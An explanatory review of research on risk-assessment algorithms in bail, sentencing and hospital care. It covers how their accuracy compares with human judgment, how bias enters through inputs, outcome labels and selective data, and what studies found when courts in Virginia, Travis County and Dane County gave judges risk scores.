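The New York algorithm was a research model, and few courts use anything like it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal justice agency, Pennsylvania's parole board, that used advanced machine learning to assess risk. The weights in the Public Safety Assessment seem to come from an ordinary regression, then rounded to whole numbers. A common measure of such tools is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

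People can predict about as accurately as scores like these. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) gave 400 people recruited online 50 short descriptions each of real defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Their answers were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the commercial score COMPAS. Tan and colleagues' comparison drew on the same set of predictions. Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions was as accurate as COMPAS, for which the company collects 137 facts about each person.

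In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each prediction whether it was right. When Lin, Jung and colleagues removed that feedback, people fell well behind the algorithms. Algorithms also did better than people on three other datasets, and when the descriptions included more risk factors.

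Courts are closer to the harder conditions. A judge learns weeks or months later, if at all, whether a defendant came back, and she never learns whether the people she detained would have. *Psychological AI* still cites the original finding as showing that COMPAS cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers, while arguing for simpler formulas. That argument doesn't depend on whether lay people can match COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods mixed, and suggest that the usual inputs, such as age and criminal history, may be too few and too simple for elaborate models to exploit.

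Neither experiment is strong evidence about judges, though, because judges also have private information. The experiments do suggest that we shouldn't assume an aid is useful just because it uses a formula. A tool with an AUC of 0.65 may be little help to an experienced judge who gets the obvious cases right, but quite a lot of help to one who doesn't.

### How bias gets into the formula

A formula that predicts better than people can still be unfair. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, noted that either the inputs or the outcome being predicted may reflect past discrimination. Researchers call it label bias when the recorded outcome is distorted, as in the earlier example of two neighbourhoods with equal crime but unequal policing.

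Inputs can cause problems even if the outcome is recorded perfectly. In an invented example, two groups each have 100 defendants, 40 of whom are active offenders. In each group, 20 of the active offenders would reoffend if released, as would six of the other 60 defendants. Police watch group B much more closely. In group A, 20 of the active offenders and none of the others have an earlier arrest on record. In group B, all 40 active offenders and 20 of the others do.

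In the two groups together, 40 percent of the people with an earlier arrest would reoffend, compared with about 17 percent of those without one. The arrest is a useful predictor, and a formula that flags anybody who has one gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 26 | 26 |
| Flagged as high-risk | 20 | 60 |
| Flagged, but would not reoffend | 10 | 38 |

The groups are equally dangerous, but group B has nearly four times as many false alarms. An earlier arrest is weaker evidence of danger in group B because people in that group are arrested more readily.

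Something similar seems to happen with real records. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) mentions a study of a reform that sharply reduced prison terms for technical violations of probation (breaches of its rules). The reform nearly eliminated the racial disparity in imprisonment among people on probation, with no significant increase in the disparity in reoffending. This suggests that such violations are weaker evidence of risk when the person is Black. A formula that counts them equally for everyone would overstate the risk of Black people on probation.

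Leaving race out of the formula doesn't solve this, because other facts are correlated with race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give age as an example. Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, and risk tools generally use age. Leaving out group membership can even do harm. They cite evidence that treating women like men with the same record overstates how likely the women are to reoffend.

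Selective recording is harder to reason about because it can bias a formula in either direction. Suppose that among 100 white and 100 Black defendants with similar records, 30 in each group would offend if released. A judge detains 20 of the white defendants, including ten who would have offended. Of the 80 she releases, 20 offend, or 25 percent. She is harsher towards the Black defendants and detains 40. If she picks those 40 at random, about 12 of them would have offended, and 18 of the 60 she releases do, or 30 percent. If she picks well and detains 18 who would have offended, only 12 of the 60 she releases offend, or 20 percent.

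A formula trained on the released defendants, using some input correlated with race, would therefore rate Black defendants as riskier than white ones if she had picked at random, and as safer if she had picked well. The two groups were equally risky in both cases, and she was as harsh in one case as in the other. Knowing that past judges discriminated therefore isn't enough to tell which group a formula trained on their cases will rate as riskier.

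The same selection occurs outside the courtroom. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* predicts which people stopped by police were carrying a weapon, with a model trained on stops in which an officer had chosen to frisk the person. Medicine adds a complication, because a decision may change the outcome as well as determine whether it is observed. If a hospital gives extra care to patients it considers fragile, many of them will do well, and a model trained on the hospital's records may predict low risk for fragile patients. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) showed that methods designed to correct a faulty outcome measure become much less reliable when decisions affect outcomes in this way.

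### Bail recommendations without race

Arnold and colleagues measured how unequal a bail algorithm's advice would be in New York City. They trained a machine learning model without data on race or ethnicity and set it to recommend release for 73 percent of defendants, the share that judges released. They then compared its advice for white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, with misconduct defined as a missed court date or a new arrest.

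Their measure is a weighted average of two gaps:

Δ = (gap among people who would not commit misconduct) × (1 − *μ*) + (gap among people who would) × *μ*

Each gap is the share of white defendants recommended for release minus the corresponding share of Black defendants, and *μ* is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released. Δ therefore measures unwarranted disparity.

Invented numbers for 100 Black and 100 white defendants illustrate the calculation. Thirty of the Black defendants would commit misconduct if released, and the algorithm recommends release for 70 Black defendants, including 15 of those 30. It therefore recommends release for 50 percent of those who would commit misconduct and 79 percent of those who would not. Twenty-five of the white defendants would commit misconduct if released, and the algorithm recommends release for 80 white defendants, including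 15 of those 25. The corresponding rates are 60 percent and 87 percent.

The raw gap in recommendations is ten points. The gap is also ten points among people who would commit misconduct, and about eight among the rest. Since 27.5 percent of the 200 defendants would commit misconduct, the weighted average of these two gaps, Δ, is about 8.6 points. Most of the raw gap is therefore unwarranted, even though the white defendants in this example are a little less risky as a group.

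To calculate this for real defendants, Arnold and colleagues needed to know how many people of each race would commit misconduct and how many of those the algorithm would release. They estimated both figures by extrapolating across judges to a hypothetical one who releases everybody. The algorithm recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This difference accounted for 77 percent of the raw racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, inspired by a widely used pretrial tool, had a similar disparity, so machine learning did not cause it.

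Most of the disparity came from defendants who would go on to miss court or be arrested. Among them, the algorithm was more likely to give a favourable recommendation to white defendants than to Black defendants. The disparity also grew as the researchers made the algorithm more lenient, which matters for a county that wants to use one to release more people.

The measure doesn't show that biased data caused the 77 percent, because Arnold and colleagues define discrimination broadly enough to include what economists call accurate statistical discrimination. As explained earlier, calibrated scores generally produce unequal error rates when groups have different rates of misconduct, and this would make Δ positive even if every record were perfect. The 77 percent also doesn't show that the algorithm was worse than the judges. The corresponding share for the judges was around two thirds, but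 that is a share of the gap in their decisions, while the 77 percent is a share of the gap in the algorithm's recommendations.

The same economists later tried to remove the disparity. Their 2024 paper, *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traces it to inputs that differ between groups even among people who would have behaved the same way. In the earlier example, harmless people in group B have more recorded arrests than those in group A. An analyst who can estimate these differences can subtract them from the inputs before making a prediction. The economists estimated them by again using the random assignment of New York judges.

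The adjusted algorithms eliminated the measured discrimination and were also more accurate. Making a formula fairer normally reduces its accuracy, but the unadjusted algorithm had learned only from released defendants, and the new method corrected for that too. A county that copied the method would need enough randomly assigned judges, some of them very lenient. It would also need data on race, so it couldn't use the method under a rule that kept race out of the process altogether.

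### Predicting cost when the aim was health

The clearest example of a badly chosen outcome comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The data covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large hospital. Patients in the top 3 percent of scores qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th percentile and that cutoff, their own doctors decided whether the programme would help them.

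The programme was for people with serious health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. Sicker people do cost more on average, and hospitals have good records of costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the score was calibrated across the two groups as a predictor of cost.

At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, so the score was not calibrated for illness. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions because they received less care, partly owing to poorer access and less trust in doctors. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It correctly predicted that the health system would keep spending less on these patients, and the hospital read the low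 predicted spending as a sign of good health.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of the bias by simulating a fairer selection of patients. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

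The researchers repaired the algorithm by changing its target and keeping the same inputs. Working with the manufacturer, which had data on about 3.7 million patients, they trained a version to predict a combination of health and cost. Under the original algorithm, Black patients in that dataset had a combined total of nearly 49,000 more active chronic conditions than they would have had if they were as healthy as white patients with the same scores. The new target reduced this excess by 84 percent.

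The doctors saw the patients, could consider things the score left out, and were free to refuse or enrol people in the middle range. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, their choices undid a small part of the bias, but much less than a better prediction target would have. The finding comes from only one hospital, but it is a reason not to rely on human review to catch a mistake that is built into every score and can't be seen in any single case.

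### When correction is more likely than inheritance

Noise is the easiest fault to correct, because a fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The model of New York's judges outperformed them even though it learned only from their own decisions. It would also have repeated every error the judges shared, just as an algorithm trained on recruiters' past hiring decisions would repeat the recruiters' shared errors.

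A formula can correct an error that people share, such as overweighting the charge, only if it learns from an outcome close to what the decision is supposed to achieve. A missed court date is fairly close in a city where the law makes it the only concern, but health spending was not close enough to health. Outcomes must also be recorded for nearly everyone, or decision-makers must differ enough in their decisions for researchers to estimate the rest. Finally, the decision-makers' errors must outweigh the benefit of their private information. Rambachan's results suggest this is most likely for people whose recorded facts put them at very high or very low risk.

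An unwarranted disparity can survive better prediction. It tends to persist if the same recorded fact means different things in different groups, or if the groups have different rates of the outcome and the formula treats everyone with the same score alike. Research models in New York predicted considerably better than judges did, but their advice was still unequal until someone deliberately adjusted it. Ludwig and Mullainathan take some comfort from the fact that such problems are easier to find and fix in a formula than in a person. The hospital score supports them, since the manufacturer could change one target variable and rescore millions of patients. But the manufacturer could also have kept using the wrong variable for just as many patients.

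Even a good formula helps only if it changes judges' decisions. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes "human use bias," which means that people respond inconsistently to a score depending on whom it describes. Bail decisions present a more basic obstacle. The simulated gains in New York come largely from cases where the score and the charge suggest different levels of risk, such as when a defendant has a minor charge but a long history of missed court dates. A judge who gives too much weight to the charge will probably find the score least convincing in those cases.

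## What changed when courts gave judges risk scores?

Courts in Virginia, Texas and Wisconsin introduced risk scores in ways that let researchers measure how judges used them. Judges in all three places moved some decisions towards the scores, but none of the studies found a clear fall in crime. Each place used a different tool, and the best known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool used in Dane County, Wisconsin.

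### From nine facts to a recommendation

Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for developing the PSA. Its nine inputs are age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier misdemeanour convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Court staff can find them all in the records without interviewing anyone.

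The formula adds up points for these facts to produce its two six-level scores and its violence flag. A score is a rank, not a percentage, so a county has to check its own records to learn how much risk a 4 or a 5 represents. In New Jersey, 9 percent of people with the lowest score for new crime faced a new charge while on release, compared with 53 percent of people with the highest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which promotes the tool, reports these figures in *PSA Research*, its list of studies. The list also reports an AUC of 0.62 for missed court dates and 0.65 for new arrests in Fulton County, Georgia, so the PSA ranked people there better than chance but made many mistakes.

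A separate rule, called the Decision Making Framework, turns the risk scores into a recommendation. This rule varies with local law, policy and resources, so a defendant could get identical scores in two counties but opposite recommendations. If a recommendation seems too harsh, the county's rule may be at fault rather than the prediction.

### A ticked box in Virginia

Virginia built a risk score for judges to use at sentencing, to choose which nonviolent offenders to divert from jail or prison. The state had abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent offenders in 1994, which meant it would need more prison beds. To free some up, it set a goal of diverting a quarter of nonviolent offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in the working paper *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened after the score went into use statewide in July 2002.

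The score predicted whether someone would be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It was used for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences if they had no violent convictions and the state's voluntary guidelines recommended jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor added up points for the person's age, gender, job, marital status, charge and criminal record. If the total was below a cutoff, they ticked a box on the judge's cover sheet marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could then choose probation or a shorter jail term, or ignore the recommendation.

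To find out whether judges paid attention, Stevenson and Doleac compared people who scored just above the cutoff for a diversion recommendation with people who scored just below it. The two groups should be almost equally risky, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably an effect of the recommendation. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Judges clearly noticed the recommendations for diversion, but they followed only 44 percent of them.

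Stevenson and Doleac found that the score led to no net change in the chance of incarceration or the length of sentences. They compared the change in sentences for defendants the score covered with the change over the same years for defendants it didn't cover, which should remove any general trend in sentencing. The score could only recommend leniency, but judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher, which cancelled out the shorter sentences for people with low scores.

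Crime could still have fallen, because judges were now jailing somewhat riskier people in place of safer ones. Stevenson and Doleac counted new felony convictions within three years of sentencing, including time spent in custody, so locking up the people most likely to reoffend should have lowered the figure. Their main estimate was a statistically significant rise of about one percentage point, but few results were significant when they tried other time periods and measures of reoffending. A few versions pointed to fewer new charges after five to seven years, but sentences also seemed slightly longer in those data, so people may have had less time out of custody to offend.

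Weak prediction could be part of the reason. Under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's models explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. But a model can explain little of the variation and still separate higher-risk people from lower-risk people. If half of a group has an 8 percent chance of reoffending and the other half has an 18 percent chance, knowing which half each person belongs to explains only about 2 percent of the variation. Virginia's score did sort many defendants by risk, but it isn't clear how much of this judges already knew.

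Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether prison made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would have cancelled the benefit of locking them up. They found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

### Why judges spared the young

Virginia's score added 13 points for being under 30, but only nine for five or more earlier terms of incarceration as an adult. Judges were reluctant to sentence people more harshly because of their youth. Among people with the same score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23, whether or not the score recommended diversion.

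Stevenson and Doleac think judges probably spared some of the riskiest people because they saw young people as less culpable. Young people are more impulsive and more easily influenced by friends, and many grow out of crime. Every American state has a separate juvenile justice system, and some also require or allow more lenient treatment for people in their early twenties. A sentencing judge may legitimately consider blame as well as risk, so this looks like a case of the omitted payoff problem. A researcher who assumed that judges wanted only to prevent crime would count their leniency as a prediction error.

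The sentencing records can't prove why judges were lenient towards young people. A judge who didn't realise how strongly youth predicts reoffending would be just as lenient. But judges were also more likely to divert women and unemployed people than others with the same score, which is consistent with mercy. Leniency towards the young was also an established practice long before courts introduced the score.

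Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are reluctant to jail young people at bail hearings too, even where the law requires them to consider only risk. If so, Kleinberg and colleagues may have counted some deliberate leniency as error in their simulation of New York's courts, and so overstated the possible gains from an algorithm. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously explain why New York judges gave so much weight to the current charge.

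After Virginia introduced a risk score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the score, it rose by 15 points. Judges' overrides therefore protected young people from most of the increase, but they also limited how much the score could reduce crime, because judges were unwilling to act on youth, one of the score's strongest predictors.

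### Race, political cover and fading use

Race was not an input to Virginia's score, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to get a low-risk rating than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Earlier incarceration and unemployment contributed most to the gap in scores. Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the score increased racial disparities in sentencing across the state. Judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly without it. But the estimate was imprecise, and they couldn't rule out that the score lengthened Black defendants' sentences by 12 percent relative to white defendants'.

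The results were worse among the half of judges who responded most strongly to the cutoff. In their courts, the chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points for Black defendants relative to white defendants, and relative sentence length rose by about 17 percent. The incarceration estimate is only weakly significant. Part of the increase came from Black defendants' higher scores, and the rest came from judges being more willing to be lenient with high-scoring defendants who were white.

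Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the longest sentence the guidelines allowed. Yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24 percent. This leniency is hard to explain as a response to new information, because the score ranked offenders against one another without giving their chance of reoffending.

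Scores may also affect sentences because judges take the blame when someone they sentenced leniently commits another crime, and a low score gives them a second opinion to point to. Several judges described this to Stevenson and Doleac. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and also found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. A change in sentences after a score arrives may therefore have little to do with better forecasting.

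Virginia's nonviolent score seems to have influenced judges less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac took as a sign that judges didn't find it useful. In a statewide survey they cite, only half of judges said they always or almost always considered it. One judge said, "I also don't go to psychics." In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Doleac reported that a reform in Kentucky had little effect on incarceration either, and that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed the recommendations.

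In the published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that the score neither detectably improved public safety nor reduced incarceration. Their simulations suggest that judges who followed it strictly would have incarcerated fewer people but given young defendants longer sentences.

### Two months in Travis County

On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, began giving risk scores to about 80 percent of the people it booked into jail. It had given almost none before then, apart from a short pilot. The tool came from Ohio. It assigned points for age, missed court dates, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug use, and sorted people into low, moderate and high risk. Pretrial officers could then recommend release to a judge.

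The county had not announced the exact date when judges would start receiving scores, so people booked just before it were probably much like people booked just after it. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared these two groups to estimate the effect of the scores. In relative terms, release without payment rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent. A 2018 working paper by Sloan and colleagues, with slightly different estimates, put the fall in detention at about 3 percentage points. Most of the benefit seems to have gone to poor defendants, who are the least able to pay for release.

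Violent crime by people awaiting trial did not increase. There was some weaker evidence of a rise in nonviolent crime.

Neither the fall in detention nor the rise in release without payment lasted more than two months. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges may have considered the scores carefully after their training and then lost interest. The evidence that the effects faded is weaker than the evidence that they occurred, because other things in a county can also change over several months. But judges in Virginia also seemed to use the score less over time, so a study that stops after a few weeks could easily overstate a score's lasting effect.

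The Travis County figures also don't show whether judges became better at choosing whom to release. Releasing more people without a rise in violent crime is a gain, but a county might achieve the same by asking its judges to be more lenient.

### The randomized trial in Dane County

Dane County randomized whether judges received risk scores from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, so cases with and without a score could be compared over the same period. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. Cases were numbered in the order they arrived, and prosecutors could not influence the numbering. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this procedure and reports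 that judges also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident in every case. Sometimes the defence lawyer also described the defendant's job and family, or the prosecutor added details about the arrest.

Ben-Michael and colleagues studied an interim sample of 1,891 first-arrest cases from the first 12 months. They compared the judge's decisions with the formula's recommendations in both the half where the judge saw the recommendation and the half where the judge did not.

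| | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Formula chose cash bail, judge a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Formula chose a signature bond, judge cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the formula | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge agreed with the formula in 70 percent of cases without seeing its advice and in about three quarters of cases when shown it, so the advice raised agreement by less than 6 percentage points. The figure in the right-hand column therefore overstates how often the judge deferred to the formula, because it includes cases where the judge would have reached the same answer anyway.

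The overall use of cash bail hardly changed because two small shifts cancelled each other out. The judge's use of cash bail rose from 43 to 52 percent of cases where the formula recommended it, and fell from 15 to 11 percent of cases where the formula recommended a signature bond. This change in who got cash bail would improve decisions if the people who newly got it were riskier than the people who newly avoided it.

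Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's accuracy. With new crime as the outcome, neither false positives nor false negatives changed significantly, either among all defendants or among men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants separately. Imai and colleagues had earlier found evidence, which they described as only suggestive, that the advice made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

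Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a better rule for when to show the judge the advice. Their best rule was to show it only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and new crime. This would have lowered the share of mistaken decisions by just one percentage point.

### The formula and a language model on their own

Automatically following the PSA recommendation would have produced more false positives than the judge did. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. The formula's overall error rate for non-white defendants was also significantly higher than the judge's.

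Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge was clearly better than the formula if wrongly imposing cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as releasing someone who commits a new crime. At lower ratios, neither was clearly better. The formula was not clearly better at any ratio they tested, from one hundredth to one hundred.

This is a fair test of the recommendation Dane County used, but it's less informative about the scores. The formula recommended cash bail more often than the judge imposed it, and comparing them at the same rate would have been a better test of which predicted more accurately. The county could have matched the judge's rate by changing the Decision Making Framework to recommend cash bail in 25 percent of cases.

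The researchers similarly tested the language model Llama 3 by giving it the PSA's inputs for each defendant and asking it to choose between cash bail and release. It was also harsher than the judge, with many more false positives overall and in every group they examined. The estimates of its false negatives were generally too uncertain to show whether it did better or worse than the judge. Current models are much more capable than Llama 3, so this result is a poor guide to how they would decide. But a better model given the same few facts about age and criminal history would still lack the police account and whatever the judge heard at the hearing.

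### Weak scores and bail that seldom deters

The final results came in January 2024, when Danser, Greiner and colleagues confirmed in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the advice modestly influenced decisions. For example, among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45 percent got a signature bond with the advice, compared with 58 percent without it. Most of the difference came from more people getting cash bail of $500 or less.

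These changes made no detectable difference to anything the county had hoped to improve. People committed a new crime in 28 percent of cases with the advice and 27 percent without it, a gap that chance could easily produce. Danser and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or measures of racial fairness.

The trial's null result makes a large benefit very unlikely, but the advice could still have reduced new crime by one percentage point, a change too small for the trial to detect. The interim sample contained about 40 percent of the trial's cases, which implies roughly 4,700 in all. With that many cases, chance alone could shift the difference in new crime by about two percentage points.

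Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not sort people well by risk in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores, so moving cash bail from low scorers to high scorers would mostly replace one group with another of about the same risk.

Judges' choices about whom to release could make the scores look a little weaker than they were, because the comparison includes only people who spent some time out of jail. If the riskiest high scorers stayed in jail, the rest would look safer than high scorers in general. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since about three quarters of defendants in the interim sample got a signature bond.

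The other explanation is that cash bail rarely changed what people did. Danser and colleagues estimated that only about 5 percent of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The other 95 percent would behave the same way under either. Suppose the advice had led the judge to switch 100 of every 1,000 defendants from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5 percent of them would be deterred by cash bail, the switch would have prevented misconduct by five people per 1,000, too few for a trial of this size to detect.

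A more accurate PSA wouldn't fully solve this problem. The PSA predicts who will misbehave on a signature bond, but to reduce crime the court would need to know whose behaviour cash bail would change, and those may be quite different people. The 5 percent estimate is also less certain than the trial's main results because it depends on stronger assumptions.

If the estimate is roughly right, most cash bail in Dane County did nothing to prevent crime or missed court dates. An aid could then do more good by persuading judges to impose less of it. Imai and colleagues similarly suggested, from the preliminary data, that the PSA's recommendations were too severe unless the county considered misconduct very harmful, and that the judge's own decisions might be too severe as well. This explanation wouldn't apply to sentencing in Virginia, where incarceration did reduce reoffending.

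Harvard's Access to Justice Lab, which ran the trial, also planned a randomized study with Polk and Linn counties in Iowa. In January 2024, the lab was still investigating whether the same two explanations applied elsewhere. In their 2026 review of the field, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treated Dane County's trial as the first of its kind and reported no results from another court.

### Reforms that brought more than a score

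Most other studies of courts are observational, and their results often look more encouraging. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 review by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues that combined 22 of them. The pooled odds ratio was 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 0.63 would reduce an incarceration rate of 50 percent to about 39 percent, and one of 0.85 would reduce a reoffending rate of 27 percent to about 24 percent.

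Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, but the reduction in incarceration is much larger than any effect found in Virginia, Travis County or Dane County. It may be an overestimate, because Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

Courts often adopt a score as part of a larger reform, which can bias estimates of the score's effect. New Jersey introduced the PSA in January 2017 along with changes that nearly eliminated money bail. Its jail population fell from 15,006 in 2012 to 8,482 in 2018, but we can't tell from those two numbers how much the score contributed. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the pretrial release rate for people facing felony charges rose from 72 to 81 percent with no change in the share who avoided a new arrest, but the court also started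 using less money bail at the same time.

The research organisation MDRC studied reforms in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, in its *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. After the county adopted the PSA, it released more people without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. However, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the largest change in release conditions came at the first hearing before a magistrate, before anyone had completed the PSA, so the magistrates couldn't have been responding to the scores. The researchers suggested that adopting the tool had helped to change the local culture. That may be a real benefit, but it isn't evidence that scores improve anyone's predictions.

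In Lucas County, Ohio, the share of released people who missed court fell from 30 to 24 percent after courts began using the PSA, and new arrests also fell. But during the same period, fewer people were booked on minor charges and more on serious ones. The researchers also could not reproduce the results of an earlier published analysis of the county.

The evidence on race has similar weaknesses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2024 review by Lawson and colleagues of 21 articles found little sign that risk tools had affected racial and ethnic groups differently, but that high-quality studies were scarce. Stevenson and Doleac had several years of data on felony sentences in Virginia and still couldn't rule out a moderate increase in the relative length of Black defendants' sentences. Weaker studies that find no difference are even less able to rule one out.

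## Do human overrides add knowledge or error?

Judges often override a formula, and courts have good reasons to let them. Manchanda and colleagues mention errors in the data and unusual facts that make a formula unreliable in a particular case. They add that we may see a human decision about an individual as more legitimate than a rule.

Overrides that add knowledge and overrides that add error look the same in a table. The Harris County magistrate who released a man because he had been in custody on the day he missed court used a fact that the county's data lacked. But a judge who releases someone because the charge is minor, despite a long history of missed court dates, reintroduces the error that the formula was meant to remove.

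### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 80 of every 100 defendants and detaining the other 20. A judge instead releases ten of the 20 and detains ten of the 80. She still releases 80 people, so any change in misconduct comes from the swap. If the ten people the algorithm would have detained each have a 40 percent risk of misconduct, and the ten it would have released each have a 20 percent risk, the swap adds about four cases and prevents about two, a net increase of about two cases per 100 defendants.

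For a judge who swaps *n* people, the general formula is

change in misconduct = *n* × (average risk of those she releases − average risk of those she detains)

These are the true risks of the people she picks, which may differ from the risks their scores suggest. If she has good private information, the ten flagged people she releases might have a 15 percent risk, and the ten cleared people she detains might have a 35 percent risk. The same number of overrides would then prevent a net two cases.

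Overriding the score for irrelevant reasons does harm. If the judge chose her ten people from each group at random, they would on average be as risky as the rest of their group, and the flagged group is riskier as long as the score predicts anything. Her overrides therefore do harm unless her private information is good enough to offset that whole difference in risk.

Some judges also want to release more or fewer people than the algorithm recommends. Researchers therefore set the algorithm to release people at the same rate as each judge, as in the contraction method, so that strictness alone doesn't count as an error.

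### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues made this comparison for 62 bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city described earlier, extrapolating across judges to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released. The judges received a printed report with two six-level scores, a recommendation and the facts behind them. It also included details the algorithm didn't use, such as race, gender, address, telephone number and a detailed description of the charge. In about a tenth of cases, a pretrial officer noted an aggravating factor, usually that the defendant seemed to threaten other people. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes.

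The algorithm recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges released 54 percent of them and detained 12 percent of those the algorithm would have released. Out of every 100 defendants, judges therefore released about nine and detained about ten against the algorithm's advice. Judges did pay some attention to the recommendations, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention.

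Misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the judges' own release rates. Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, so the difference is about two extra cases per 100 defendants, as in the invented example. Spread over nine or ten swaps per 100 defendants, that difference implies that the people judges released against the advice were roughly 20 percentage points riskier than the people they detained against it. Angelova and colleagues estimate that following the algorithm would have prevented about 300 offences a year without detaining more people.

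An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than a lottery that released the same share of defendants. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 percent figure in the version they published in 2025, and add that most judges did no better than chance.

A lottery would release people of average risk, and the people judges released seem to have been slightly riskier than that. Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could therefore have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants by releasing everyone. The number of misconduct cases would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been released.

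The lottery estimate of 69 percent has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 percent to nearly all. The estimated average increase of 2.4 points is much more precise, with a standard error of half a point.

Angelova and colleagues repeated the comparison within groups of defendants defined by age, race, education and the severity of the charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. These comparisons help test whether judges did worse because they were pursuing another aim, such as mercy towards the young. A judge who was lenient towards young people for that reason, but otherwise predicted well, would not do badly against the algorithm among defendants of similar age.

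The less accurate judges did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness either. About a third of all judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have less of this unwarranted disparity than it did. In a 2022 draft, Angelova and colleagues reported that the less skilled judges widened the gap, while the more skilled ones narrowed but did not close it.

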